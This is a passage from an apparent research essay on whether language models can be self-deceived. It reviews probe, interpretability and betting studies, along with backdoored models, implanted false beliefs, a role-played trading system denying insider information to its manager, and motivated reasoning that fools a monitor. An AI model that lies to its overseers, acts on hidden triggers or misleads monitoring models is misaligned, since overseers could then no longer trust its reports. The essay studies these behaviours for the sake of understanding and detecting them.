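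Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made a more careful comparison. For each question they gathered many plausible answers, scored every answer by some method, and defined knowledge relative to that method as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to words, such as the probability of writing the answer or of calling it true. An internal score may use the model's activations. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

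The experiment used three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and a probe supplied the internal score. The probe had a higher K than the best external score for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, but ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies widely between models.

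One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The researchers paired each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. The correct answer ranked higher in three pairs when ranked by the probability of writing each answer, and in all eight when ranked by the probe. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

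This is good evidence that a network can contain an answer it almost never gives. But Gekhman and colleagues did not alter the information to see whether the model used it, so their results don't show that it affected behaviour. They also don't show that the report pathway lacked access to it. When Gemma judged suggested answers instead of producing its own, it gave "Volvo Buses" a 0.98 probability of being true, although it gave "BMW Group" the same. Across the study, asking models to judge an answer revealed more knowledge than any other external method. Gekhman and colleagues compare the failure to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, which is not self-deception.

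### Using information without reporting it

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026), a study of how models keep track of several characters at once, matches the causal test more closely. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool." A probe could read Alice's trait from the activations at the words about Alice and also from those at the words about Bob, where the network stores it in a largely separate format.

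Bogdan and Lindsey then changed this second copy of Alice's trait. When they asked whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits, pushing the copy towards the opposite of Bob's trait made the model more likely to answer yes. When they asked whether anyone in the list was tall, replacing the copy had "virtually zero impact". The same information therefore affected one answer and not another, with 200 trials in each experiment. (The interventions differed somewhat. For the question about opposites, the researchers added a weak push to the activations, because a stronger one made the model lose track of Bob's trait.)

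Yet the model isn't self-deceived about Alice, because it answers the direct question correctly using the first copy, at the words about her. The access definition therefore requires that the report pathway be unable to reach any copy of the truth. A researcher who found only the copy at Bob's words, and saw that it had no effect on the direct answer, might wrongly conclude that the model could not report Alice's height.

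Bogdan and Lindsey also tried sentences that should force the model to store two facts at a single word: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance at recalling who prepared or consumed which item, though most models did almost perfectly when each fact had its own sentence. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, usually got the difficult version right. These errors could occur because the network holds the facts somewhere it can't use them to answer, but the researchers did not show that the missing facts were decodable for these sentences. In either case, the model has no motive for the errors, because it gains nothing from them.

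*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines which of a model's internal representations the model can put into words, working mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in activation space for each token in the model's vocabulary. Pushing the activations along that direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand prompts, to write the token now or later. Combinations of a few of these directions make up what the paper calls the J-space.

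In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby instead.

They then separated the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance. When they swapped this part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the outside part at the same strength. The outside part's effect disappeared when they stopped it from changing the J-space, which suggests that the reports in this experiment depended almost entirely on the J-space. A probe trained on the whole representation could therefore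 rely mostly on a part that has little direct effect on what the model says.

The most relevant experiment used eight short passages, each in a language that was never named in the text. For a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the words of the question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

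The intervention changed the model's reports and left another behaviour alone, which is the reverse of the result that the access definition requires. But while the swap is in place, the model arguably meets the definition. It reports French but writes Spanish, so information about the language must still be guiding the continuation. Gurnee and colleagues don't draw this comparison, and they created the conflict themselves through the intervention. Their experiment makes it plausible that a large network could use information that doesn't reach its reports, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training ever produces such a network.

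The researchers found something different when they tested how models keep track of line width. The model continued a passage whose lines were roughly equal in length, breaking its own lines at about the right column. No numbers appeared in the J-space as it wrote, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the width instead, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. With the same swap, it answered 65. The pattern held across eleven passages.

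Gurnee and colleagues compare the unreported line width to blindsight, in which people with damage to part of their visual field can guess where an object is while reporting that they see nothing. The comparison fits the model only while it is continuing the text, because the model gave the width when asked, whereas a person with blindsight still reports seeing nothing. The model's report pathway was therefore able to use the information, although it wasn't doing so before the question.

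### Reports about the model's own workings

Models can be wrong about themselves as well as about the outside world or the text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, adds two numbers such as 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the total while another works out that it must end in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

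The model's explanation is false, and its real method clearly affects its answers. But performing a computation is different from having information about it. A pocket calculator adds without containing any description of how it adds. Researchers can find the rough total and the final digit inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that doesn't mean the network represents that it adds this way. To meet the access definition, it would need a state that represents the method and affects something else, such as the model's predictions of which sums it will get wrong. Without such a state, the model more likely learned to describe addition from human-written text and learned to add separately.

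Researchers are still investigating whether models can report on their own states at all, and the answer affects how to read the causal test. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain privileged access. I know I am hungry without watching my own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from what I say or how I look. A model might likewise be able to learn about its own states in a way nobody else can, or it might guess them from evidence anyone could use.

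*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on this mixed. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into the activations of Anthropic's models and asked whether the models noticed anything. It concludes that models have some ability to report their own states, most clearly Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but acknowledges that nothing in training resembles having a concept inserted.

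*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions two kinds of evidence for introspection. In the first, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input text predicted the labels equally well, so the models may not have needed introspection. In the second, models had to detect tampering with their activations, but they could not reliably distinguish it from changes to the text, so they may only have noticed that something was odd.

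In the causal test, the text stays the same when the researcher changes z, so the model can't use clues in the text to tell the two settings apart. It could still detect that something odd had happened and answer differently for that reason. The researcher should therefore check that the report follows the value of z, so that the report is "Canberra" when the state represents Canberra and "Sydney" when it represents Sydney. If the answer only becomes vague or erratic, the model may not have accessed the information.

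### Is blocked access self-deception?

A critic could object that the access definition would make every model self-deceived about nearly everything it does, since most computation inside a network never reaches a report. Most of what happens in a human brain also goes unreported. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) opens by noting that circuits in readers' brains are adjusting their posture as they read, and nobody would call a reader self-deceived for not reporting this.

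The definition avoids most of this because it requires both a false report about p and information about p that the report pathway can't reach. The line-width case doesn't qualify because the model gives the width when asked. The copy of Alice's trait doesn't qualify because the model uses another copy to answer correctly, nor does the addition case unless someone finds a state that represents the method.

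The objection still has some force, because a false report can have an ordinary cause. Suppose that a network learns facts about drug doses from medical records and uses them to fill in prescriptions, but never connects them to its answers to patients' questions. It would meet all three conditions, but Gur and Sackeim would say that it lacks a motive for being unaware, and Mele would say that nothing biased its treatment of the evidence. I think they would be right not to call it self-deceived. "Blocked access" is more accurate, because "self-deception" also suggests why access is blocked, which the causal test can't show.

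The cause may matter less to someone building a lie detector, because a truth probe would flag this network's false answers just as it would flag the divided model's.

### What it takes to show that a model cannot report something

The harder objection is that researchers can observe only that a model did not report something under the prompts they tried, which doesn't show that it cannot. Sonnet 4.5 would have seemed unable to report line width if researchers had watched it only while it continued a passage. Gekhman and colleagues' models showed more knowledge when they judged answers than when they produced them, and Liu and colleagues suspected that a different wording would have changed their results.

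Further training makes this even harder. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to report low-level internal signals. The results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without that fine-tuning. If a model can report z only after such training, the training may have revealed existing access or created it. The same uncertainty applies to the fine-tuned GPT2-XL.

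A reasonable rule is to count only methods that leave the network's parameters unchanged. New prompts, worked examples and more room for reasoning can show that a model already had access to the information. Fine-tuning shows only that a slightly different model has access, so it doesn't refute the claim that the original lacks it.

The researcher should then say which prompts she tried and how small the effect was. Suppose that changing z changes none of the model's reports in n independent trials. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate of change could still be as high as

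1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With eight trials that is about 31 per cent, and with a hundred it is about 3 per cent. More trials rule out smaller effects for prompts of the kind she used, but they provide no evidence about kinds she didn't try. Repeated failures to find a candid prompt under which the report follows z make the claim of blocked access more credible but can't prove it, since a single such prompt would refute the claim.

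If reports depend on the J-space as heavily as Gurnee and colleagues found in the experiment with named concepts, a researcher could check whether z ever enters the J-space, and whether forcing z in makes the model report it. If z never entered under a wide range of direct questions, that would be better evidence of a block than false answers alone. At present the check would be unreliable for many propositions, because the lens finds directions only for single tokens. It might detect "Canberra", or at least a recognisable part of the word, but it might miss a proposition that takes a whole sentence to state, even if the model were about to report it.

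## Second definition: beliefs that guide decisions but differ from what is said

Showing that information cannot reach a model's reports is difficult, and the divergence definition doesn't require it. Instead, a researcher compares what the model says about a proposition p with how it chooses when something depends on p. By this definition, the model is self-deceived about p if three conditions hold:

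1. The probability of p that best explains the model's choices differs from the probability it reports.
2. The difference lasts, so that it recurs across conversations, wordings and kinds of choice while the network's parameters stay the same.
3. The report is sincere, which means that it expresses something the model believes at the time.

The probability that best explains the choices is the decision-implied credence ("credence" is the philosophers' word for a degree of belief). The gap is then

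gap = reported credence − decision-implied credence.

Suppose that a model manages the maintenance budget of a chemical plant. When an engineer asks about a seal, the model says that it is safe with probability 0.9. If the seal fails, the plant loses 100, and the model can buy cover that repays the whole loss. The engineer raises the price step by step and finds that the model will pay up to 70. A risk-neutral buyer, who cares only about the average result, buys whenever

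price < 100 × P(seal fails).

The model stops at 70, so if it is risk-neutral, its choices imply a 0.7 probability of failure and a 0.3 probability that the seal is safe. The gap between the 0.9 it reported and the 0.3 its choices imply is 0.6. If it had acted on its report, it would have stopped at 10.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a version of this procedure. They showed models a table of past cases and had them decide whether to label a new case positive, while varying the costs of a false positive and a false negative. A model that minimises its expected cost chooses "positive" when

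P(positive) > cost of false positive ÷ (cost of false positive + cost of false negative).

Nine pairs of costs set this cut-off at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If a model chooses "positive" at cut-offs up to 0.3 and "negative" from 0.4 upwards, its decision-implied credence lies between 0.3 and 0.4. Choices that switch back and forth match no single credence, and Sun and colleagues made this comparison only where the model switched once.

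### Other explanations for a gap

The figure of 0.3 for the seal depends on the assumption of risk neutrality. A cautious buyer pays more than the average loss, so caution could make a model look as if it doubted its own report. A standard way to represent caution is to suppose that the buyer values the logarithm of its wealth. If such a buyer has 200 and believes its own 0.9, the highest price x it will pay satisfies

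log(200 − x) = 0.9 log 200 + 0.1 log 100,

which gives x ≈ 13.4. Moderate caution therefore moves the price from 10 to about 13, nowhere near 70. To reach 70, the buyer's whole wealth would have to exceed the possible loss by less than a thousandth of a unit.

Nobody knows whether a model's choices follow a logarithm, however, and there is a way to avoid the assumption. The researcher offers the model a choice between two tickets. One pays 100 if the seal fails, and the other pays 100 with a known chance k. If u is the value the model places on money, it should prefer the first ticket when

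P(fails)·u(100) + [1 − P(fails)]·u(0) > k·u(100) + (1 − k)·u(0).

This simplifies to P(fails) > k for any u, as long as the model prefers 100 to nothing and its utility doesn't otherwise depend on whether the seal fails. The value of k at which the model's choice switches is its decision-implied credence in a failure.

A model may also misunderstand the task or do the arithmetic badly. To check for this, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the relevant probability and asked it only to choose an action. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose the best action, so its errors in the full task may mostly reflect a mismatch between its reported probabilities and its choices. With reasoning switched off, its choices agreed with the supplied probability only 87 to 90 per cent of the time, so a mismatch in that setting could come from poor decision-making alone.

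Finally, the question and the choice are different prompts, which may lead the model to different answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which reasoning text the model had written. If a researcher takes the probability from one conversation and the choice from another, some gap between them is likely even when the model is not deceiving itself. She can reduce this problem by sampling many answers and by asking for the probability and the choice in separate continuations of the same reasoning text.

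### Stated and revealed beliefs

Researchers compared words with choices to study attitudes before they applied the comparison to probabilities. Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure automatic associations in people. They tested eight models that could pass explicit tests of social bias, and found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health when the models paired words or chose between two candidates. This resembles a person who sincerely endorses equality but still discriminates. However, an association between two words isn't a degree of belief, and a model that rejects a stereotype may be expressing a value rather than making an estimate. Because the models' statements and choices don't concern the same proposition, the results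 don't show a gap between the credence a model states and the credence that guides its choices.

Betting experiments come closer to this definition. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about future events on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions that opened after the models' training data ended. They then gave each model 100 dollars and a market price and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.8 should bet on it if the market price implies 0.6. No model in any setting bet on the side favoured by its stated or token-based confidence more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not.

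This result is worth taking seriously for two reasons. Most of the models had bet sensibly on a fair coin, so they seemed to understand the task. They also tended to choose the same side whether Pal and colleagues told them to maximise money or its logarithm, with a correlation of around 90 per cent, which looks more like a stable second belief than noise. The models saw the market price only when they bet, but this doesn't explain the result, because a model that lowers its estimate from 0.8 towards a price of 0.6 is still above 0.6 and should still bet on the event.

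A simpler mistake could explain some of these bets. Suppose a model gives an event an 80 per cent probability and the market price implies 90 per cent. The best bet is against the event, because the market overprices it. A model that simply backs the likelier outcome will consistently bet on the event instead. The coin test can't detect this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. A researcher would need to repeat the test with a weighted coin before treating such bets as evidence of a second belief.

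*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* illustrates a different problem. In this experiment, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer cost λ points. With confidence c, answering is worthwhile when c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, or

c ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ).

At a penalty of 10, the model should answer only if it is at least 91 per cent confident, and at a penalty of 100, only if it is at least 99 per cent confident. GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of about 51 per cent on a very hard exam but, like the other models, almost never abstained. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

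The models answered at almost every penalty, more likely out of habit than because they were nearly certain. Since their choices barely changed with the stakes, those choices don't reveal the models' credences. If they did, answering despite a penalty of 100 would imply a credence above 0.99, and the gap for GPT-5-nano would be about −0.48. The stated confidence was still informative. When Wang and colleagues applied the formula for GPT-5-nano using its stated confidence, its average penalty-adjusted score rose from −0.69 to almost zero.

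### A belief too few, or a number out of place

These studies assume that the researcher knows what the model is trying to achieve. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that doesn't require this knowledge. Suppose a model reports a 30 per cent chance of heart disease for two patients but diagnoses the disease only in the first. If patients like the first have the disease more often than patients like the second, the model's diagnosis used information that its report left out. If the report expressed everything the model believes about the disease, also knowing the diagnosis should not improve a prediction of who is ill.

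Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, and all 16 combinations failed because the model's choice always added information to its report. Adding the choice reduced prediction error by about 15 per cent for Llama and only 5 or 6 per cent for the others. But the test has two weaknesses as a measure of self-deception. A report that varies randomly around the model's real belief will fail, because the choice supplies information lost in the noise. And a report that is wrong by a fixed rule will pass, because anyone who knows the rule can recover the belief from the report, so the choice adds nothing. This would happen if the maintenance model always said 0.9 when it acted on 0.3, and 0.95 when it acted on 0.5. Yamin and colleagues also caution that passing does not rule out deliberate misreporting.

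Smolin and Wilder tested the same idea from the other direction, by checking whether one hidden number per case could predict everything a model said and did. Their cases were patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the secret werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each of 500 cases in each field, a model answered 16 prompts, three with an estimate of how likely something was and thirteen with a decision. Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number from one group of answers and used it to predict the other.

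For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. A single stated probability did over 90 per cent as well as a number inferred from all the other answers. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, which should be necessary if a model has one belief for talking and another for acting, but found no detectable improvement.

This is the best evidence so far that capable models do not have separate beliefs for words and choices, at least on these subjects. It does not rule out a fixed distortion, since one number would still predict both the distorted reports and the choices. Smolin and Wilder therefore checked the probability at which the choices switched. They presented the same decision as a probability cut-off, as a pair of penalties for errors and as a bet. For instance, a model told to act above 20 per cent also faced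 a bet that won 4 points or lost 1. The strongest of the three models they illustrated switched close to the instructed point in all three versions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet, which Smolin and Wilder note could be risk aversion.

Other experiments connect stated confidence with choices. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, state their confidence and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence tracked this decision more closely than it tracked whether the answer was right. Shifting Gemma 4's activations along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how it behaved when it could abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence and confidence calculated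 from token probabilities independently help predict abstention. Stated confidence and choices therefore appear to share some causes but not all.

Training can make a model's decisions diverge from its stated beliefs even when the model is hiding nothing. Sun and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for good decisions on three tasks and gave it no feedback on its stated probabilities. Its decisions improved, but its stated probabilities barely did. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model learned to go from evidence to action without estimating a probability. Training helped much less when the model had to state a probability before choosing. If their explanation is right, the choices reflect a trained response, and there may be no belief guiding them.

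In all of these tasks, the models had little reason to say anything other than what they believed. The tasks don't show what happens on subjects where developers have trained a model to give a particular answer.

### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model's answer differed from its belief without a prompt asking it to lie. They gave models a list of who could contact whom, with rules such as "if A can contact B and B can contact C, A can contact C", and asked whether one person could reach another through a long chain. Later in the same conversation, they asked a simpler question that depended on the same crucial fact. They treated the simpler answer as the model's belief, citing the psychological principle that easy questions are more likely to reveal what people think. A wrong answer to the hard question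 followed by a right answer to the easy one counted towards a "deceptive behaviour" score.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model guessing at hard questions would also score highly. They therefore added a "deceptive intention" score, which for questions in their original form is

log [P(correct when the chain is complete) ÷ P(correct when a link is missing)].

A model that guesses should do equally well on both kinds of chain and score zero. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time on complete chains and 60 per cent on broken ones scores about 0.41, using natural logarithms. Wu and colleagues also asked each question in reverse and combined the results, so that a bias toward answering "yes" would cancel out. For most of the 16 models tested, both scores rose as difficulty increased. Wu and colleagues treated high scores on both measures together as strong evidence of deception.

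A model could produce both scores without saying anything it believes to be false. It might skim a chain of forty people and assume the chain is complete. It would then do better on complete chains than on broken ones, and it would still answer correctly when a short question drew its attention to the missing link.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes a more basic objection. The easy question adds text to the conversation and so changes the network's state. The answer shows what the model favours after reading that question, but it cannot establish what the model believed when it answered the earlier one. He calls this mistake "deferred commitment" and demonstrated it with a guessing game. He gave two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each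 model was in the same state each time and could not have held a different choice in each run. Yet when he asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. When the text had stated a secret choice beforehand, the models assigned that choice about 99.9 per cent of their answer probability.

Unlike in Wu and colleagues' task, the model in the game had the list of contacts from the start, so it could have worked out the easy answer before anyone asked for it. Shkolnikov's objection shows only that the later answer isn't evidence of whether it did, and that a researcher would need to examine or alter the activations while the model was answering the hard question.

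### The belief-commitment gap

The similarly named "belief-commitment gap" is easy to confuse with divergence. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models write an answer, then rate how likely it was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. The gap is the second rating minus the first. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B to give a plainly worded false answer, its correctness rating fell by about 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its defensibility rating fell less.

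Both ratings are reports, and Asad and colleagues say that they don't directly establish an internal belief. Neither requires the model to risk anything on the answer. Some invented figures for the claim "the seal is safe" show how far apart the two measures can be:

| Model | Could defend the claim | Says the claim is true | Credence implied by choices | Belief-commitment gap | Divergence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
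| Writes a false claim to order and admits its doubts | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Says the seal is safe but buys expensive cover | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

The model in the first row is like an advocate who can argue a case without believing it. It isn't self-deceived, because it states its doubts when asked. The belief-commitment gap does not identify the second model.

The ratings are useful for catching the first kind of model. Low correctness ratings separated deceptive answers from others with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when a prompt had requested falsehoods and up to 0.89 when none had. AUROC is the probability that a random deceptive answer scores as more suspicious than a random honest one, and 0.5 is chance. The method worked less well on models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as an informal greeting.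 Some of these models rated their false answers as very likely to be correct. They might have been lying in their ratings, or they might have believed the answers once the trigger appeared. Testing the models on choices that depended on the answers could have helped to tell these explanations apart, but Asad and colleagues collected only reports.

### When training replaces the belief

If training changes what a model believes along with what it says, as in the converted model, the two no longer differ and the divergence definition does not apply. Whether anyone can convert a model this thoroughly is an empirical question. Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in models and measured how deeply the models believed them. They tested whether a model used an implanted fact in related tasks, including rough numerical estimates several steps removed from it.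 They also tested whether the model maintained the fact when it scrutinised its own answer or a user challenged it, and used probes to check whether the model represented the fact similarly to its genuine knowledge.

Fine-tuning the network on artificial documents that treated a false fact as true often implanted the fact deeply, and the resulting beliefs then behaved much like genuine knowledge. Stating the fact in the prompt or directly editing the network's parameters did not implant it deeply. Even with fine-tuning, implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were brittle, and the network represented them differently from things it had learned normally.

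Conversion is therefore a matter of degree, and the partial cases are the most important for the divergence definition. A model might repeat an implanted claim about a capital city when asked directly, plan flights according to it, and still rely on the old fact in an estimate that involves the capital only indirectly. The gap between what the model says and what guides its decisions would then be zero for some choices and large for others. A researcher who tested only choices close to the training documents would wrongly conclude that the old belief was gone.

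### What a gap leaves undecided

The second model in the table above could be self-deceived, but it could equally be lying. It may believe that the seal is probably unsafe, buy cover for that reason, and tell the engineer otherwise. Cooney and colleagues' model, which uses a user's gender but denies knowing it, has the same kind of gap between what it acts on and what it says, and it is plainly lying. Ruling out risk aversion, misunderstanding and noise shows that the gap is real, but it doesn't show that the report is sincere or satisfy the third condition.

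Evidence that the model is sincere has to come from how the reported belief affects its other choices. The engineer could have the model plan inspections, predict next month's leaks and decide how many spare seals to order. If some of these choices fit a credence of 0.9 and others fit 0.3, there is some reason to think the model holds both beliefs. If every choice fits 0.3 and only the direct answer gives 0.9, the report is probably a lie or a reflex. A careful liar might plan inspections to match its story, so some of the tasks should be ones where acting on the false belief would leave the model worse off and mislead nobody.

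Varying whether the listener can be fooled also helps, because a sincere report shouldn't depend on what the listener knows. Shkolnikov gave two models a fictional role as a trading system that had used a confidential tip, then asked whether the system had received non-public information. When the manager reading the report did not already know about the tip, Gemma 4's preference for denying it was 33 percentage points higher, and Qwen 3.6's was 13 points higher. However, the effect was 59 and 25 points when he worded the question positively, and only 8 points and 1 point when he worded it negatively. With the negative wording, a lying model could easily have passed as sincere.

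## Third definition: beliefs bent by a motive

A gap between what a model says and what it does leaves open what caused the gap. The maintenance model might call the seal safe because its developers had rewarded reassuring answers. The same rewards might also have changed the belief itself, in which case the model would stop buying cover and no gap would remain. The motivated-distortion definition is about this kind of cause. By this definition, a model is self-deceived about p if three conditions hold:

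1. Its belief about p is false.
2. While the evidence about p stays the same, the belief moves towards whatever an incentive or a trained preference favours.
3. The model would not have the false belief without that incentive or preference.

"Belief" here means the belief that guides the model's choices, so a researcher has to measure the credence implied by those choices as well as ask the model what it believes. The conditions keep the core of Mele's account and, like that account, don't require the network to still represent the truth anywhere.

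### Reversing the incentive

Suppose that engineers train two copies of the maintenance model on the same inspection records. One copy earns a reward whenever it calls a seal safe, and the other whenever it calls a seal unsafe, whatever the seal's real condition. Let p be the proposition that a particular seal is safe. The copy rewarded for "safe" reports a probability of 0.85, and the copy rewarded for "unsafe" reports 0.45. Reversing the incentive has moved the report by

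0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40.

This doesn't show what either copy believes, because the engineers rewarded both for what they said. So the engineers look at choices that the reward never covered, such as those involving the tickets that pay out if the seal fails. If those choices imply credences of 0.80 and 0.40, the incentive has distorted what the copies believe. If both copies choose as though the probability were 0.60, the incentive has distorted only what they report.

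| Case | Reported, "safe" rewarded | Reported, "unsafe" rewarded | Implied by choices, "safe" rewarded | Implied by choices, "unsafe" rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent belief | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Bent report | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Plain bias | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The bent belief would barely show up under the divergence definition, because the gap between report and choices is only 0.05 for either copy. For the bent report, the gaps are 0.25 and −0.15. Plain bias is an error that stays the same when the incentive switches to favor the other answer. For instance, the mistaken model would still answer "Sydney" if a later test rewarded "Canberra" more.

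A third copy, trained without either reward, helps to settle which copies are self-deceived. Suppose its choices imply a 0.60 probability that the seal is safe. If the seal is safe, the copy rewarded for "unsafe" meets the definition, because it has a false belief that it would not have had without the reward. If the seal is unsafe, the copy rewarded for "safe" is wrong at 0.80, but the third copy is wrong too, so the reward only strengthened an error that the records would have produced anyway.

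The example assumes that the engineers can tell an incentive from evidence. In principle they can, because evidence is more likely to turn up if p is true than if it is false, or the reverse:

odds of p afterwards = odds of p before × P(signal | p) ÷ P(signal | not p).

A reward given for saying "safe" whatever the seal's condition has a ratio of 1, so it should not change the network's belief about the seal. But the network may be unable to tell that the reward doesn't depend on the seal's condition. Developers usually reward correct answers, so a network that concluded from its rewards that seals are safe might have mistaken those rewards for feedback on whether its answers were correct. Its mistake would then be much like that of the converted model, which trusted misleading documents. The engineers could reduce this problem by including seals that the records clearly show to be broken,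 so that the reward visibly conflicts with the facts.

### What can count as a motive

Mele explains self-deception by people's desires. Nobody knows whether a network has desires, but the definition doesn't require them. A motive can be anything that favours a conclusion for reasons unrelated to its truth, provided that a researcher can vary the motive without changing the evidence. Candidates include reward history, instructed goals and personas.

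Reinforcement training changes a network's parameters so that outputs that scored well become more likely, but the model receives no reward when a user later asks it a question. The coffee drinkers in Kunda's experiment had something to lose as they read about caffeine, whereas a trained network has only the habits that past rewards left behind. Some of these habits are more like preferences than others. A model that only produces the word "safe" has a reflex, but if it also orders fewer inspections when it predicts bad results, and finds fault only with those with unfavourable results, it is treating evidence in the way that Mele describes.

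An instructed goal is easier to vary because the researcher only has to change the prompt. However, the instruction is often to produce one-sided output. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court as a judge, as a lawyer for one side, or with no role. Summaries written as a lawyer for one side left out more of the facts. The slant towards the client was small and inconsistent. By one measure, summaries written for the defence included favourable facts at a rate 1.2 percentage points higher than unfavourable ones, while the difference was 4.7 points in summaries with no role. The prompts for defence lawyers also included an instruction to summarise arguments that supported the client. A lawyer can do this without believing that the client is innocent, and the experiment gives no evidence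 that the models believed it.

A persona is a character that the prompt tells a model to adopt. Many personas come with opinions, which makes them awkward to treat as motives, because someone who starts with a different opinion can reasonably reach a different conclusion.

### Rewards against written principles

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, came close to the design with reversed rewards. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on five tasks. One task rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. The other four used two sets of choices, one between a safe option and a gamble, and the other between a payoff now and a larger one later. They trained on each set twice, rewarding opposite recommendations. For every request, the model wrote 16 responses, each with a chain of thought, and the training favoured the highest-scoring response over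 the lowest-scoring one. The scores did not depend on how well the model reasoned.

They then gave the trained models new examples and a list of principles that conflicted with what the training had rewarded. As training went on, the models followed the principles less often and wrote more strained arguments for ignoring them. Under principles that favoured long-term benefit, one model chose the immediate payoff and wrote that it might not even need the reward in a year. Another wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would help combat racism.

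To score the arguments, Howe and Carroll used a larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It read the principles, the request and the chain of thought, and gave a rating from 1 for fully genuine reasoning to 5 for fully motivated reasoning. The average rating rose over training across the five tasks. As a check, one of the researchers rated 50 examples on the same scale. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and came within one point of each other in 46. With the scale split into low ratings (1 and 2) and high ones (3 to 5), Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where

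kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement is good, but all 50 examples came from one round of training on one task, and the rater was not neutral. Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once, so they give no error bars. The models' arguments could mislead a small monitoring model into approving answers that it rejected when shown them alone.

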